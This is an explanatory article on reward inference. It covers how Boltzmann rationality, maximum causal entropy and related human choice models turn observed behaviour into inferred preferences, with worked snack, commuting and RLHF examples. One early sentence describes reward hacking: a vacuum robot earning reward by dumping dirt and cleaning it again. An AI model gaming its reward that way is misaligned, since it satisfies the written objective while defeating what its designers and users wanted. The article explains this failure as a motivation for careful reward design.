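# Boltzmann rationality and other models of human choice in reward inference

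## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. A reward function represents those wants by giving each outcome or course of action a number for how much the person wants it. Machine learning researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Economists worked on the same problem separately, in a branch of econometrics called dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) found that the two fields had converged on similar equations.

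An observer cannot tell what someone wants from behaviour alone. A man who reaches for a second slice of cake may want it, or he may have meant to stop at one. To infer what he wants, the observer needs a human model, which is an assumed map from a reward function to behaviour (some papers call it a planner or a behavioural model). Two observers with different human models can watch the same man for a week and still reach opposite conclusions about what he wants.

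### Why designers infer rewards

For some tasks, a designer can simply write down the reward. In chess, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and Rawat and Rust note that programs have learned from that reward, through self-play, to beat the best human players. But Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that even putting a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when the robot has only camera pixels to go on, and that most real tasks need far more complex ones, especially when people are involved. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example. Most drivers could list what matters on the road, but hardly any could put a number on how much speed is worth a given loss of safety.

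A badly written reward does harm because a good learner maximises what the designer wrote. If a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, it earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Skalse and Abate (2023) argue in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that for tasks such as getting a robot arm to grasp an object safely or a language model to always be polite, it is extremely difficult to write a reward that no system could maximise in an unintended way.

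Instead of inferring a reward function, the designer could have the machine copy the person, which is called imitation learning. Copying works best when the machine faces the same situations the person did. A reward function is useful in a wider range of situations because the machine can use it to compute new behaviour when its surroundings change. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) gave this reason for preferring reward functions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application of reward inference that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

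Finding better routes is a different goal from learning what travellers want. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes between imitating a person and learning their preferences. For imitation, it hardly matters whether the learned reward matches the person's intentions, as long as it helps the machine do the task. Learning the person's preferences does require that match, so a mistake in the human model can spoil the result even when the machine predicts behaviour well.

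### The parts of a decision problem

Researchers usually describe the person's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Arora and Doshi (2021) use the example of a driver approaching a difficult merge at a freeway entry ramp. The states could be the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, and the actions could be to brake, hold speed or accelerate. A recording of one approach from start to finish is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. An observer can try to learn from many such trajectories how much the typical driver cares about safety and about speed.

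A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "at this gap and this speed, brake with probability 0.8". To compare actions one needs their Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward of taking it now and acting well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × the highest Q-value available in s′ ]

Here s is the present state, a is the action and s′ is the state that follows. The second term accounts for the action's later consequences. Braking at the ramp delays the driver by a second or two but may prevent a collision, so it can have the highest Q-value of the available actions even though its immediate reward is low. In reward inference, the observer typically treats the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as known and infers R.

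### Bayes' rule for reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir treated each action as a piece of evidence about R. The observer begins with a prior, which is a probability for each candidate reward function before any behaviour has come in. The human model then supplies the likelihood: the probability of the observed behaviour if a certain reward function is the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the observation:

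P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / P(behaviour)

The denominator is the same for every candidate reward function, so comparing two of them only requires multiplying their prior odds by the ratio of their likelihoods.

The same behaviour usually fits several reward functions, which is why it helps to keep a whole distribution over them instead of picking the best one. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a small MDP in which the expert's preferred action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain the expert's policy. The prior can help to choose among these explanations, since a designer may know that most states matter very little, or that a few goal states carry nearly all the reward.

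To write down a likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir had to assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that stays fixed over time, whatever happened earlier. The second assumption lets the observer multiply the probabilities of individual choices as if each were a separate draw. This convenient assumption is also a claim about how people choose. Someone who takes fruit on Tuesday because she had cake on Monday does not fit it, unless the state includes Monday's snack.

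The posterior also determines what the machine does next. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the machine minimises expected loss by following the optimal policy for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A wrong posterior can therefore directly cause wrong behaviour.

### Perfect choice, and what one slip does to it

The first algorithms used the simplest model of human choice, which assumes that the person always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

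Their central result is a test for whether a reward function fits. Suppose that the person takes action 1 in every state. Jordan Alexander's 2018 introduction for the online magazine The Gradient, *Learning from humans*, gives the condition under which this policy is optimal. For every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P₁ and Pₐ are tables of transition probabilities under actions 1 and a, I is the identity matrix, and R lists the reward of each state. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for someone who always takes action 1. The condition therefore requires that switching to action a never leads, on average, to more valuable states. Each row of the condition is a linear inequality in R, so linear programming can search through the reward functions that satisfy it.

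Too many reward functions make a person's observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added preferences of their own, favouring reward functions that left a wide gap between the best action and the next best, and reward functions with few non-zero entries.

If a model assumes perfect choice, a single mistake can rule out the person's true reward function. A commuter who wants to get home fast takes the fastest road at 99 junctions and misses the turn at the hundredth. Under her true reward function, the model gives that wrong turn a probability of zero. The likelihood of the whole trip is the product of the probabilities of her choices, so it is zero too. Bayes' rule then gives her true reward function a posterior probability of zero, however high its prior was, and no later choices can raise it.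 The only reward functions left are those under which missing the turn was also a best choice, such as one that rewards driving past a certain shop.

If someone chooses between cake and fruit every day and takes cake on 99 days and fruit on one, a model of perfect choice implies that she values the two exactly equally, since only a tie makes both choices optimal. Except in ties, an optimal policy picks a single action in each state, but real people in the same observed state choose differently. Rawat and Rust call this problem "statistical degeneracy". In their theorems on wrong human models, Skalse and Abate exclude behaviour that is impossible under the assumed model, so that their results hold for every algorithm, however it handles such behaviour.

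Human mistakes are too common to exclude in practice. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes human actions as imprecise in space and time and only roughly planned compared with a robot's movements. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) lists further reasons why an expert's demonstrations may be suboptimal: biases in planning, sensitivity to risk, false beliefs about how the world works, and teaching. A person who is teaching may exaggerate a movement so that a watcher will understand it, deliberately giving up some reward.

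Ng and Russell left suboptimal behaviour for later research. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, credit Ratliff and colleagues with the first explicit treatment of it, in 2006. Ratliff's group added slack variables, which let the demonstrated behaviour fall short of the best by some amount but don't give the probability of a mistake. A year later, Ramachandran and Amir modelled the probability of a human's action as proportional to the exponential of its Q-value times a constant, so that better actions are more likely but none is impossible. This model is now known as Boltzmann rationality.

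They tested the Bayesian method on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated agent. One learned by trial and error, and they stopped its training slightly before it reached the best policy. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both agents, the method recovered the reward function and a corresponding policy with substantially less error than Ng and Russell's algorithm. This is good evidence for allowing for mistakes when inferring rewards, but weak evidence about people, because the agents were programs with mild faults that the experimenters chose.

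### Ten choices and two verdicts

If a model allows for mistakes, one mistaken choice no longer reduces the probability of the person's actual goal to zero. But allowing for mistakes doesn't identify which choices were mistakes, and a small example shows how much the inferred goal depends on this.

On ten days a person passes a counter with cake and fruit on it and takes one of them. She takes cake 7 times and fruit 3 times. The observer considers two reward functions. Under hypothesis F she prefers fruit: fruit is worth 2 to her and cake 1. Under hypothesis C cake is worth 2 and fruit 1. Both start at 50%. (Perfect choice is of no use here. Each hypothesis forbids some of the ten choices, so both have likelihood zero and Bayes' rule has nothing left to divide.)

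In the first human model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(value). If F is true, she picks cake with probability e¹/(e¹ + e²), which is 0.27, and fruit with probability 0.73. If C is true, these probabilities are swapped. Each cake she takes therefore multiplies the odds for C by 0.73/0.27, which is e, and each fruit divides them by e. Seven cakes and three fruits give odds of e⁷/e³ = e⁴, or about 55 to 1, that she prefers cake, which is a posterior probability of 98%.

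Now suppose that only the human model changes. The sight of cake adds 2 to its pull on her without changing its value to her, and the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(pull). If F is true, cake has a pull of 1 + 2 = 3 against 2 for fruit, and she takes cake with probability 0.73. If C is true, cake has a pull of 4 against 1 for fruit, and she takes cake with probability 0.95.

| Human model | Hypothesis | Chance of cake | Chance of fruit | Likelihood of the ten choices | Posterior |
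|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice follows value | F (prefers fruit) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00004 | 2% |
| Choice follows value | C (prefers cake) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.0022 | 98% |
| Visible cake pulls harder | F (prefers fruit) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.0022 | 97% |
| Visible cake pulls harder | C (prefers cake) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00008 | 3% |

Under the second model, the same ten choices favour F by about 29 to 1, so changing the model of the human reverses the conclusion. Each cake she chose raises the odds for C by a factor of only 1.3, because the display would draw in a fruit lover too. Each fruit she chose raises the odds for F by a factor of 5.7, because she took it despite the display's pull, so the three fruits together outweigh the seven cakes.

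The reversal does not require a large bias. With these ten choices, the inference favours fruit once the assumed extra pull exceeds about 0.9, which is less than the difference in value between the two snacks.

Watching her for more days at the same counter would not show whether she loves cake and sometimes slips or loves fruit and is tempted by the display. The two winning rows of the table both give a 0.73 chance of cake, so they fit any further record of her choices equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that the observer needs only the reward function, but inferring it from behaviour takes some knowledge of how the person plans. Putting the cake in a cupboard to see whether she turns to fruit would be a sensible experiment, but it also relies on an assumption about people, that hiding the cake removes its pull without changing its value to her.

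Someone might object that the pull is a preference. She takes the cake when she sees it, so she wants it then, and the observer shouldn't call that an error. The objection hardly matters for predicting her next snack, since both accounts give cake a 73% probability. It matters a lot for a machine that does her shopping, which would buy cake under one account and fruit under the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) has a general version of the second model, in which a demonstrator follows r + ε, the true reward plus a deviation. The choice probabilities depend only on the sum, so the designer needs an assumption or further evidence to decide how much of it to count as reward.

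Even under the first model, which has no special pull in it, her three choices of fruit can be read in two ways. Ramachandran and Amir treat the randomness as error, so she wanted cake and chose badly on three days. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same exponential formula by assuming a person who never errs. On the economists' account, she has some extra reason each day that the observer cannot see, perhaps a heavy lunch or a ripe pear, and she chooses perfectly given that reason. The odds for cake are 55 to 1 either way, but the two readings differ on whether she got what she wanted on the three fruit days. Every human model in the field separates preference from error, and each does so differently.

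## The Boltzmann model: better options are exponentially more likely

At the snack counter, the model in which choice simply follows value was the plainest case of Boltzmann rationality. In its general form, the probability that a person picks option c from her choice set is

P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) / Σ exp(β × U(c′))

where U(c) is what the option is worth to her, β is the rationality parameter, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the sum:

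P(a) / P(b) = exp(β × [U(a) − U(b)])

The odds between two options therefore depend only on β and the gap in value. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at very large β she almost always picks the best option. A negative β would describe someone who tends to pick what she likes least. The model's name comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula gives the probabilities of a physical system's states from their energies. Ramachandran and Amir kept the analogy and called 1/β a temperature. They interpreted β as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well.

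Unlike taking a snack, driving home involves dozens of choices in a row, and the formula doesn't specify what U should be when an early choice limits the later ones. Researchers have used three quantities for U: the Q-value of each action, the total reward of the whole trajectory, and a modified Q-value derived from the principle of maximum causal entropy.

### One action at a time

In symbols, Ramachandran and Amir's rule for single actions is

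P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a))

The star marks the ordinary Q-value, which assumes that the person never slips after the current choice. This is slightly odd, because the model allows her to slip now. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a self-consistent version, in which the Q-value also allows for her later slips.

The difference can change which action counts as a mistake. Suppose a walker can take a plain path worth 2.9, or a path to a second junction with one exit worth 3 and another worth 1. With perfect choices later on, the junction is worth 3 and the plain path is a small mistake. But a walker with β = 1 would take the worse exit 12% of the time, which brings the junction's value down to 2.76. If she knows this about herself, the plain path is the right choice. (The self-consistent version has a technical drawback,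 since more than one policy can be consistent with itself. Cundy and Filan noticed no trouble from this in practice.)

Psychologists use a related method, Bayesian inverse planning, to infer people's goals from their actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) for this method.

### Whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, scored complete trajectories instead. If ζ is a trajectory,

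P(ζ) ∝ exp(reward of ζ)

The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and the weights include β as a factor. Two routes with the same total reward are equally likely.

The action form breaks that rule. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. Route 3 leaves at the first junction, while routes 1 and 2 share a stretch of road and split later. At the first junction the driver sees two equally good actions, so the action form gives route 3 a probability of 50% and routes 1 and 2 25% each. On the return trip the junctions come in a different order, and the percentages change. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this effect, known as label bias, can mean that the best policy is not the most probable one. The trajectory form gives each route a probability of one third. Whether that is more realistic depends on whether drivers pick a whole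 route before they leave or decide at each junction.

To compare the two forms on real drivers, Ziebart and colleagues recorded GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from the start and the destination. The most likely route under the trajectory form shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The overlap was 77.3% for the action form and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The trajectory form also gave the real routes roughly three times as much probability as the action form did, though part of that advantage may come from fitting it within a limited class of reasonably good routes. On these trips, learning the drivers' trade-offs helped much more than choosing between the two forms. The test measured how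 well the models predicted routes, not whether they correctly identified what the drivers wanted.

### Random outcomes and maximum causal entropy

Road networks are nearly deterministic, in that a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. The trajectory form causes problems when chance affects what happens, because a trajectory then includes outcomes the person did not choose.

To handle chance approximately, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that it has little effect on behaviour and multiplied the exponential of each trajectory's reward by the probability of its chance events. The weight of an action is then the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes. A person who cares about average reward would instead weigh actions by exp(average reward). Because the exponential grows so fast, one very good outcome can dominate the average of exp(reward), even if a bad outcome is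 equally likely.

Suppose a commuter can take a train that is certain to be worth 3 to her, or a bus that has an even chance of coming on time and is worth 5 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The bus is worth 2.5 on average, so a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 who compares averages takes it 38% of the time. The trajectory form instead gives the bus a weight of (e⁵ + e⁰)/2, or about 75, and the train a weight of e³, or about 20. It therefore predicts that she takes the bus 79% of the time, as if she could make it come on time.

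In reward inference, the error is in the opposite direction. If the observer sees her take the bus 38% of the time and fits the trajectory form, he mistakes ordinary caution for dislike of the bus and concludes that a punctual bus is worth only 3.15 to her, when its true value is 5.

Rawat and Rust trace this risk-seeking bias to the kind of randomness that the 2008 method maximises. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the entropy of trajectories mixes the randomness of the person's choices with that of the world. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues introduced causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the choices. Their method considers every policy that would produce the observed feature totals on average, such as the same miles of motorway and the same number of left turns, and picks the one with the highest causal entropy. With γ as the discount factor,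 the solution is

P(a | s) = exp(β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a) + γ × V(s′) ]

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a))

These Q-values are called "soft" because they use a smoothed maximum, V, where an ordinary Q-value uses the highest value available in the next state. Chance enters only through the average in the second line, so the commuter's bus counts as 2.5 again. When nothing is random, the method gives the same probabilities as the trajectory form.

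All of these forms agree about a single choice, but they disagree about the walker and her second junction, even though it involves no chance at all:

| Form of the model (β = 1) | Value of the second junction | Chance that she heads there |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value, perfect choices later | 3.00 | 52% |
| Q-value, later slips included | 2.76 | 47% |
| Whole trajectories or maximum causal entropy | 3.13 | 56% |

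The soft value is higher than that of the best exit because V rises with every option added, even a poor one.

To fit this model, the observer guesses the reward weights, works backwards from the end of the task to get the soft Q-values, and then works forwards to find how much of each feature the resulting policy would collect. If real drivers take more left turns than the policy does, he raises the reward for left turns and repeats these steps until the policy's feature totals match the drivers'. Rawat and Rust note that these weights also make the observed choices most probable. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

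### Luce's choice axiom

Many functions besides the exponential would make better options more likely to be chosen. Four arguments lead to the exponential formula, each from different assumptions about people or about the observer.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule relating choices from different sets of options. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state it, picking x from x, y and z must have the same probability as first narrowing the three down to x and y and then picking x from that pair. The rule implies that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If someone with β = 1 values cake at 2 and fruit at 1, adding a yoghurt worth 1.5 lowers her chance of taking cake from 73% to 51% and her chance of taking fruit from 27% to 19%, but the odds between cake and fruit stay at 2.7 to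 1.

The Boltzmann formula always satisfies this independence, since the sum over the other options cancels out of the odds. This is a problem because people sometimes violate it, most obviously when two options are near-copies of each other. Cundy and Filan mistakenly write that Boltzmann rationality violates this independence.

Under Luce's rule, each option has a positive strength, and people choose each option with probability proportional to its strength. Boltzmann rationality adds the assumption that strength is the exponential of β times reward. Without that assumption, the strengths rank the options but don't measure how much more the person wants one than another.

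### Hidden reasons and the link to economics

Economists, following McFadden (1973), derive the formula by assuming the chooser makes no mistakes and representing her hidden reasons as a random term ε added to each option's value. She picks the option with the highest total. If these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

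The reason is easier to see if each option is an alarm clock that rings at random, at an average rate of exp(U). A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, so the option with the highest U + ε is the clock that rings first. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the total rate, which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. In general, β is 1/σ, where σ is the scale of the extras, so a low β means that much of what influences the person's choice is hidden from the observer.

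Rust extended this model to sequences of choices in 1987, and his review with Rawat shows that its Q-values and choice probabilities are exactly those of maximum causal entropy. So economists had been estimating the same model for decades. They usually fit it by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, and they use the results to predict behaviour under untried policies. In 2022, for example, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car buyers want and then simulated lowering taxes on new cars while raising taxes on petrol. In the simulations, most citizens were better off, tax revenue from cars rose and carbon dioxide emissions fell.

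The economists' account changes how much a person loses by making a seemingly bad choice. When she takes an option that had probability P, her hidden extra for it averages −σ × log P. Suppose σ = 1, cake is worth 2 to her, and fruit is worth 1, so she has a 27% chance of taking fruit. On days when she takes fruit, her extra averages 1.31, for a total of 2.31. On days when she takes cake, her extra averages 0.31, and the total is again 2.31. She loses nothing by taking fruit, whereas under Ramachandran and Amir's reading she loses a full point each time. A machine that took the economists' view would have no reason to stop her from taking fruit.

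The Gumbel shape is mostly a convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive but defend it because it gives closed-form expressions, which a normal distribution would not. They also assume that the hidden extras are independent from one choice to the next, again largely to keep the computation manageable. The model therefore can't account for a heavy lunch that spoils her appetite for cake all afternoon, unless the observer records the lunch.

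### A chooser who is good enough on average

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. They assume the observer knows only that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount, δ. They argue that the observer should pick the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits this fact, because any other would assume a pattern he has no evidence for.

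The derivation takes a few lines. Let pᵢ be the probability of option i and rᵢ its reward. The observer maximises −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ on two conditions: the probabilities add to 1, and the average reward Σ pᵢrᵢ equals the best reward minus δ. He attaches a multiplier μ to the condition on the total and a multiplier β to the condition on the average. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

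−log pᵢ − 1 + μ + β × rᵢ = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives pᵢ = exp(μ − 1) × exp(β × rᵢ). The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every option and only makes the probabilities add to 1, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(β × rᵢ).

In this derivation, the average shortfall determines β, and a larger shortfall always gives a smaller β. For a choice between cake worth 2 and fruit worth 1, an average shortfall of 0.1 means choosing fruit one time in ten, which gives a β of 2.2. A shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.5 gives β = 0, which is random choice.

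The maximum-entropy argument shows what an observer should assume if he knows nothing else, but he usually knows more. A diner who takes the first acceptable dish in a cafeteria line is satisficing in Simon's sense, and she could have the same average shortfall as a Boltzmann chooser. But she never takes a dish below her threshold, and her choice depends on the order of the dishes. The maximum-entropy model gives every dish some chance and ignores the order. An observer who has seen a few people in cafeteria lines has evidence the model doesn't use.

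### The cost of thinking

Ortega and Braun (2013) treat imperfect choice as the best that a limited person can do. In Cundy and Filan's account of their work, a person starts with some initial probabilities of choosing each option and spends energy to shift them towards better ones. The cost grows with the distance between her final and initial probabilities, measured by relative entropy. If p₀ stands for the initial probabilities, the best compromise between value and effort is

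P(c) ∝ p₀(c) × exp(β × U(c))

β is higher when thinking takes her less effort. Boltzmann rationality is the special case in which she starts out indifferent, so p₀ is the same for every option.

Almost everyone comes to a familiar food counter with habits. Suppose a woman values fruit at 2 and cake at 1, but habit gives her an initial probability of 80% for cake. With β = 1, she takes cake 60% of the time. She is making the best use of limited effort, yet her choices still favour the snack she likes less. The theory therefore supports the plain Boltzmann model only for people without habits, and it predicts that everyone else's choices will be systematically biased towards their habits.

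Rawat and Rust cite a similar result from economics. Matejka and McKay showed in 2015 that a person who must spend effort to learn about her options, with the effort measured by entropy, can end up with the same exponential probabilities. Their model covers a single decision. Extending it to a sequence of decisions would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

### Which mistakes the model allows

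Under this formula, a person choosing between two options takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(β × gap)), where the gap is how much worse that option is. The chance of a mistake therefore depends only on β and the gap. The table shows this chance for β = 1, along with the average loss per decision, which is the gap times the chance of a mistake.

| Gap in value | Chance of a mistake | Average loss |
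|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

Small mistakes are common and expensive ones are rare. The average loss on a choice between two options never exceeds about 0.28/β, whatever the stakes. This is plausible when people can easily see what is at stake, as when someone picks a sandwich carelessly but looks both ways before crossing a road. It is less plausible for decisions that are both important and hard. A chess player may lose the game with a move that looked fine, because the size of a blunder does not make it any easier to see. (More options also mean more errors. If one option is better by 5 than each of 99 others, a person with β = 1 misses it 40% of the time.)

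Suppose that joining a pension scheme is worth 5 more to employees than staying out, but half of them procrastinate and never fill in the form. With β = 1, the model predicts that fewer than one in a hundred would stay out. The model assumes that large mistakes are rare, so an observer who uses it and sees half of the employees stay out must conclude that they are indifferent between joining and staying out.

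The model also assumes that mistakes are not systematic. Two options of equal value are equally likely to be chosen, regardless of their position on the shelf or how brightly they are lit. Under the model, the option a person picks most often over many choices from the same set must therefore be the one she values most, and an observer treats her occasional departures from it as noise. The observer would infer that a smoker who wishes he could stop, but smokes on most days, prefers to smoke.

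### β and the scale of reward

Since β and U appear in the formula only as a product, doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir note that multiplying all the rewards by a constant multiplies all the Q-values by the same constant, so this also holds for sequences of choices. We therefore can't tell from someone's choices, however many we observe, whether they have strong preferences and choose carelessly or have mild preferences and choose carefully.

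She chose cake seven times and fruit three times at the snack counter, so the best-fitting gap in value satisfies β × gap = log(7/3), or about 0.85. If β is 1, she prefers cake by 0.85. If β is 0.1, she prefers it by 8.5 but is badly distracted.

Getting the scale of rewards wrong often does no harm when a machine serves one person, since the best action is the same at any scale. But the scale matters when the machine compares people. Suppose one diner takes cake 99% of the time, another takes it 70% of the time, and the machine assigns β = 1 to both. It infers reward gaps of 4.6 and 0.85, and gives the last slice to the first diner because she seems to want it more than five times as much. The second diner may want it just as badly but have chosen it less often because he was distracted by his phone.

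Designers usually set β to 1 or fix the overall size of the reward function by convention. To measure β separately, they need information besides the choices, such as what the person wants in a particular task.

The zero point of reward is also arbitrary, because the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values. Rewards are even less determined when people make a sequence of choices. Rawat and Rust show that, even with the scale fixed, an observer can set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability and reproduce the behaviour perfectly, however far those rewards are from the true ones. When the environment changes, though, the false rewards predict the wrong behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards, except for an unknown constant.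 The proof assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann formula, so it does not apply if they choose in some other way.

### Systematic error and the appeal of a simple formula

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that random noise cannot represent people's systematic errors. People react to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, stick too close to the first number they hear, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Many everyday problems are also too complex to solve exactly, so people rely on rules of thumb. These errors don't average out over repeated choices. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone who crosses a city by taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might have been faster. An observer who fitted the standard model to enough such trips would conclude that she enjoys sitting in taxis.

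Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point to random-utility models, in which a person maximises a randomly disturbed value, as a plausible alternative to Boltzmann rationality. This objection is weaker, because the two models give identical probabilities unless the disturbances depend on one another or don't follow a Gumbel distribution.

They favour models in which people make rational use of limited time and mental effort. They don't recommend just listing every known bias, since an observer who misses an important one would still draw false conclusions. Ortega and Braun's argument also models people as using limited resources rationally, so the disagreement is more about whether one number, β, can describe a person's limits than about bounded rationality itself.

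The best defence of the formula is that people can compute with it. Ramachandran and Amir chose it because it fitted their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". When they multiply the probabilities of many choices, the exponents add up. Ziebart and colleagues could fit their trajectory form efficiently because, when outcomes aren't random, the search for the best reward weights has no false peaks to get stuck on. This let them learn from a map with more than 300,000 road segments. A richer model of taxi drivers would have been little use for predicting their routes if nobody could fit it to the map.

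But when the aim is to learn what people want, a consistent bias becomes part of the inferred reward, and more data only make the observer more confident in the error.

### Still the usual choice in 2026

Boltzmann rationality underlies much learning from pairwise comparisons, in which people say which of two outputs they prefer. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described it as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment, though they argued for replacing it. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still called the soft Q-learning framework prevalent in inverse reinforcement learning. Both are specialists' judgements rather than counts of papers, and Rawat and Rust selected the methods closest to economics, where the Boltzmann formula is standard.

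The newer methods in their review keep the formula and improve the computation. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) estimate rewards without first modelling how the world responds to each action. Kang and colleagues (2025) do the same with neural networks, which can handle far larger problems. Lee and colleagues (2026) used a descendant of the maximum-entropy methods to study readers who decide, chapter by chapter, whether to continue with a serialised story. In their model, quitting has a known reward of zero, so they can measure the value of reading on against it.

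Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, does without the Boltzmann formula and uses a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. The theorem provides an exact test of whether any utility function that rises with every good could explain all of an agent's choices under different prices and budgets. If one could, the method constructs a family of candidates instead of a single estimate. Krishnamurthy's main example is a radar that adapts to its target, not a person. The basic test assumes perfect choice, so he adds a statistical version for noisy observations. The test can show that an agent isn't maximising any utility function of the assumed kind, which a Boltzmann likelihood can't do by itself because it gives every possible record of choices some positive probability.

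## Similar options and repeated mistakes

The Boltzmann formula makes two independence assumptions. The first is that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. The second is that once the rewards are known, a person's past choices don't help predict later ones. People tend to violate the first by treating near-copies of an option as a single option, and the second by repeating their mistakes. Two revisions of the model keep the exponential form but each drop one of these assumptions.

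### The red bus and the blue bus

The first assumption is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which follows from Luce's axiom. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that it fails for similar options. The objection became famous through an example about buses. A commuter likes her car and the red bus equally well and takes each half the time. Then a blue bus starts running on the same route at the same times. She doesn't care about the colour, so she should keep driving half the time and split her bus days between red and blue. But the Boltzmann formula assigns a probability of one third to each of three equally good options, so it predicts that she now takes a bus two days in three.

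In the economists' derivation, the failure comes from assuming that the options' hidden extras are independent. The extras of the two buses rise and fall together, because rain or a full car park is a reason to take either bus.

In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) suggests testing the independence rule by picking two options, adding or removing others, and seeing whether the odds between the two change. He defends the rule as a principle for designing artificial agents because it lets an engineer add an action without recalibrating the rest. He also says the rule fails mainly when some options are near-copies of each other.

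This failure distorts the inferred rewards. Suppose that two nearly identical paths lead around the left of an obstacle and one leads around the right, and that all three are equally good. The Boltzmann model predicts that people go left two-thirds of the time. If people instead treat the two left paths as one option, they go left half the time, taking each left path 25% of the time and the right path 50%. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 then infers that the right path has a reward log 2 (about 0.69) higher than either left path.

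### Near-copies among written answers

The same error can arise when people judge language model answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the answers they like best. Developers fit a reward function to these picks with the Boltzmann formula, then train the language model to produce answers with high reward. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward function to choices among four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's answers, the fitted function scored GPT-3.5's higher.

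If 70% of annotators prefer a GPT-4 answer but split evenly among three near-identical ones, each gets about 23% of the picks, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The formula scores each answer separately, so it ranks the GPT-3.5 answer first. More than 75% of annotators would have to prefer GPT-4 for the formula to rank its three answers higher.

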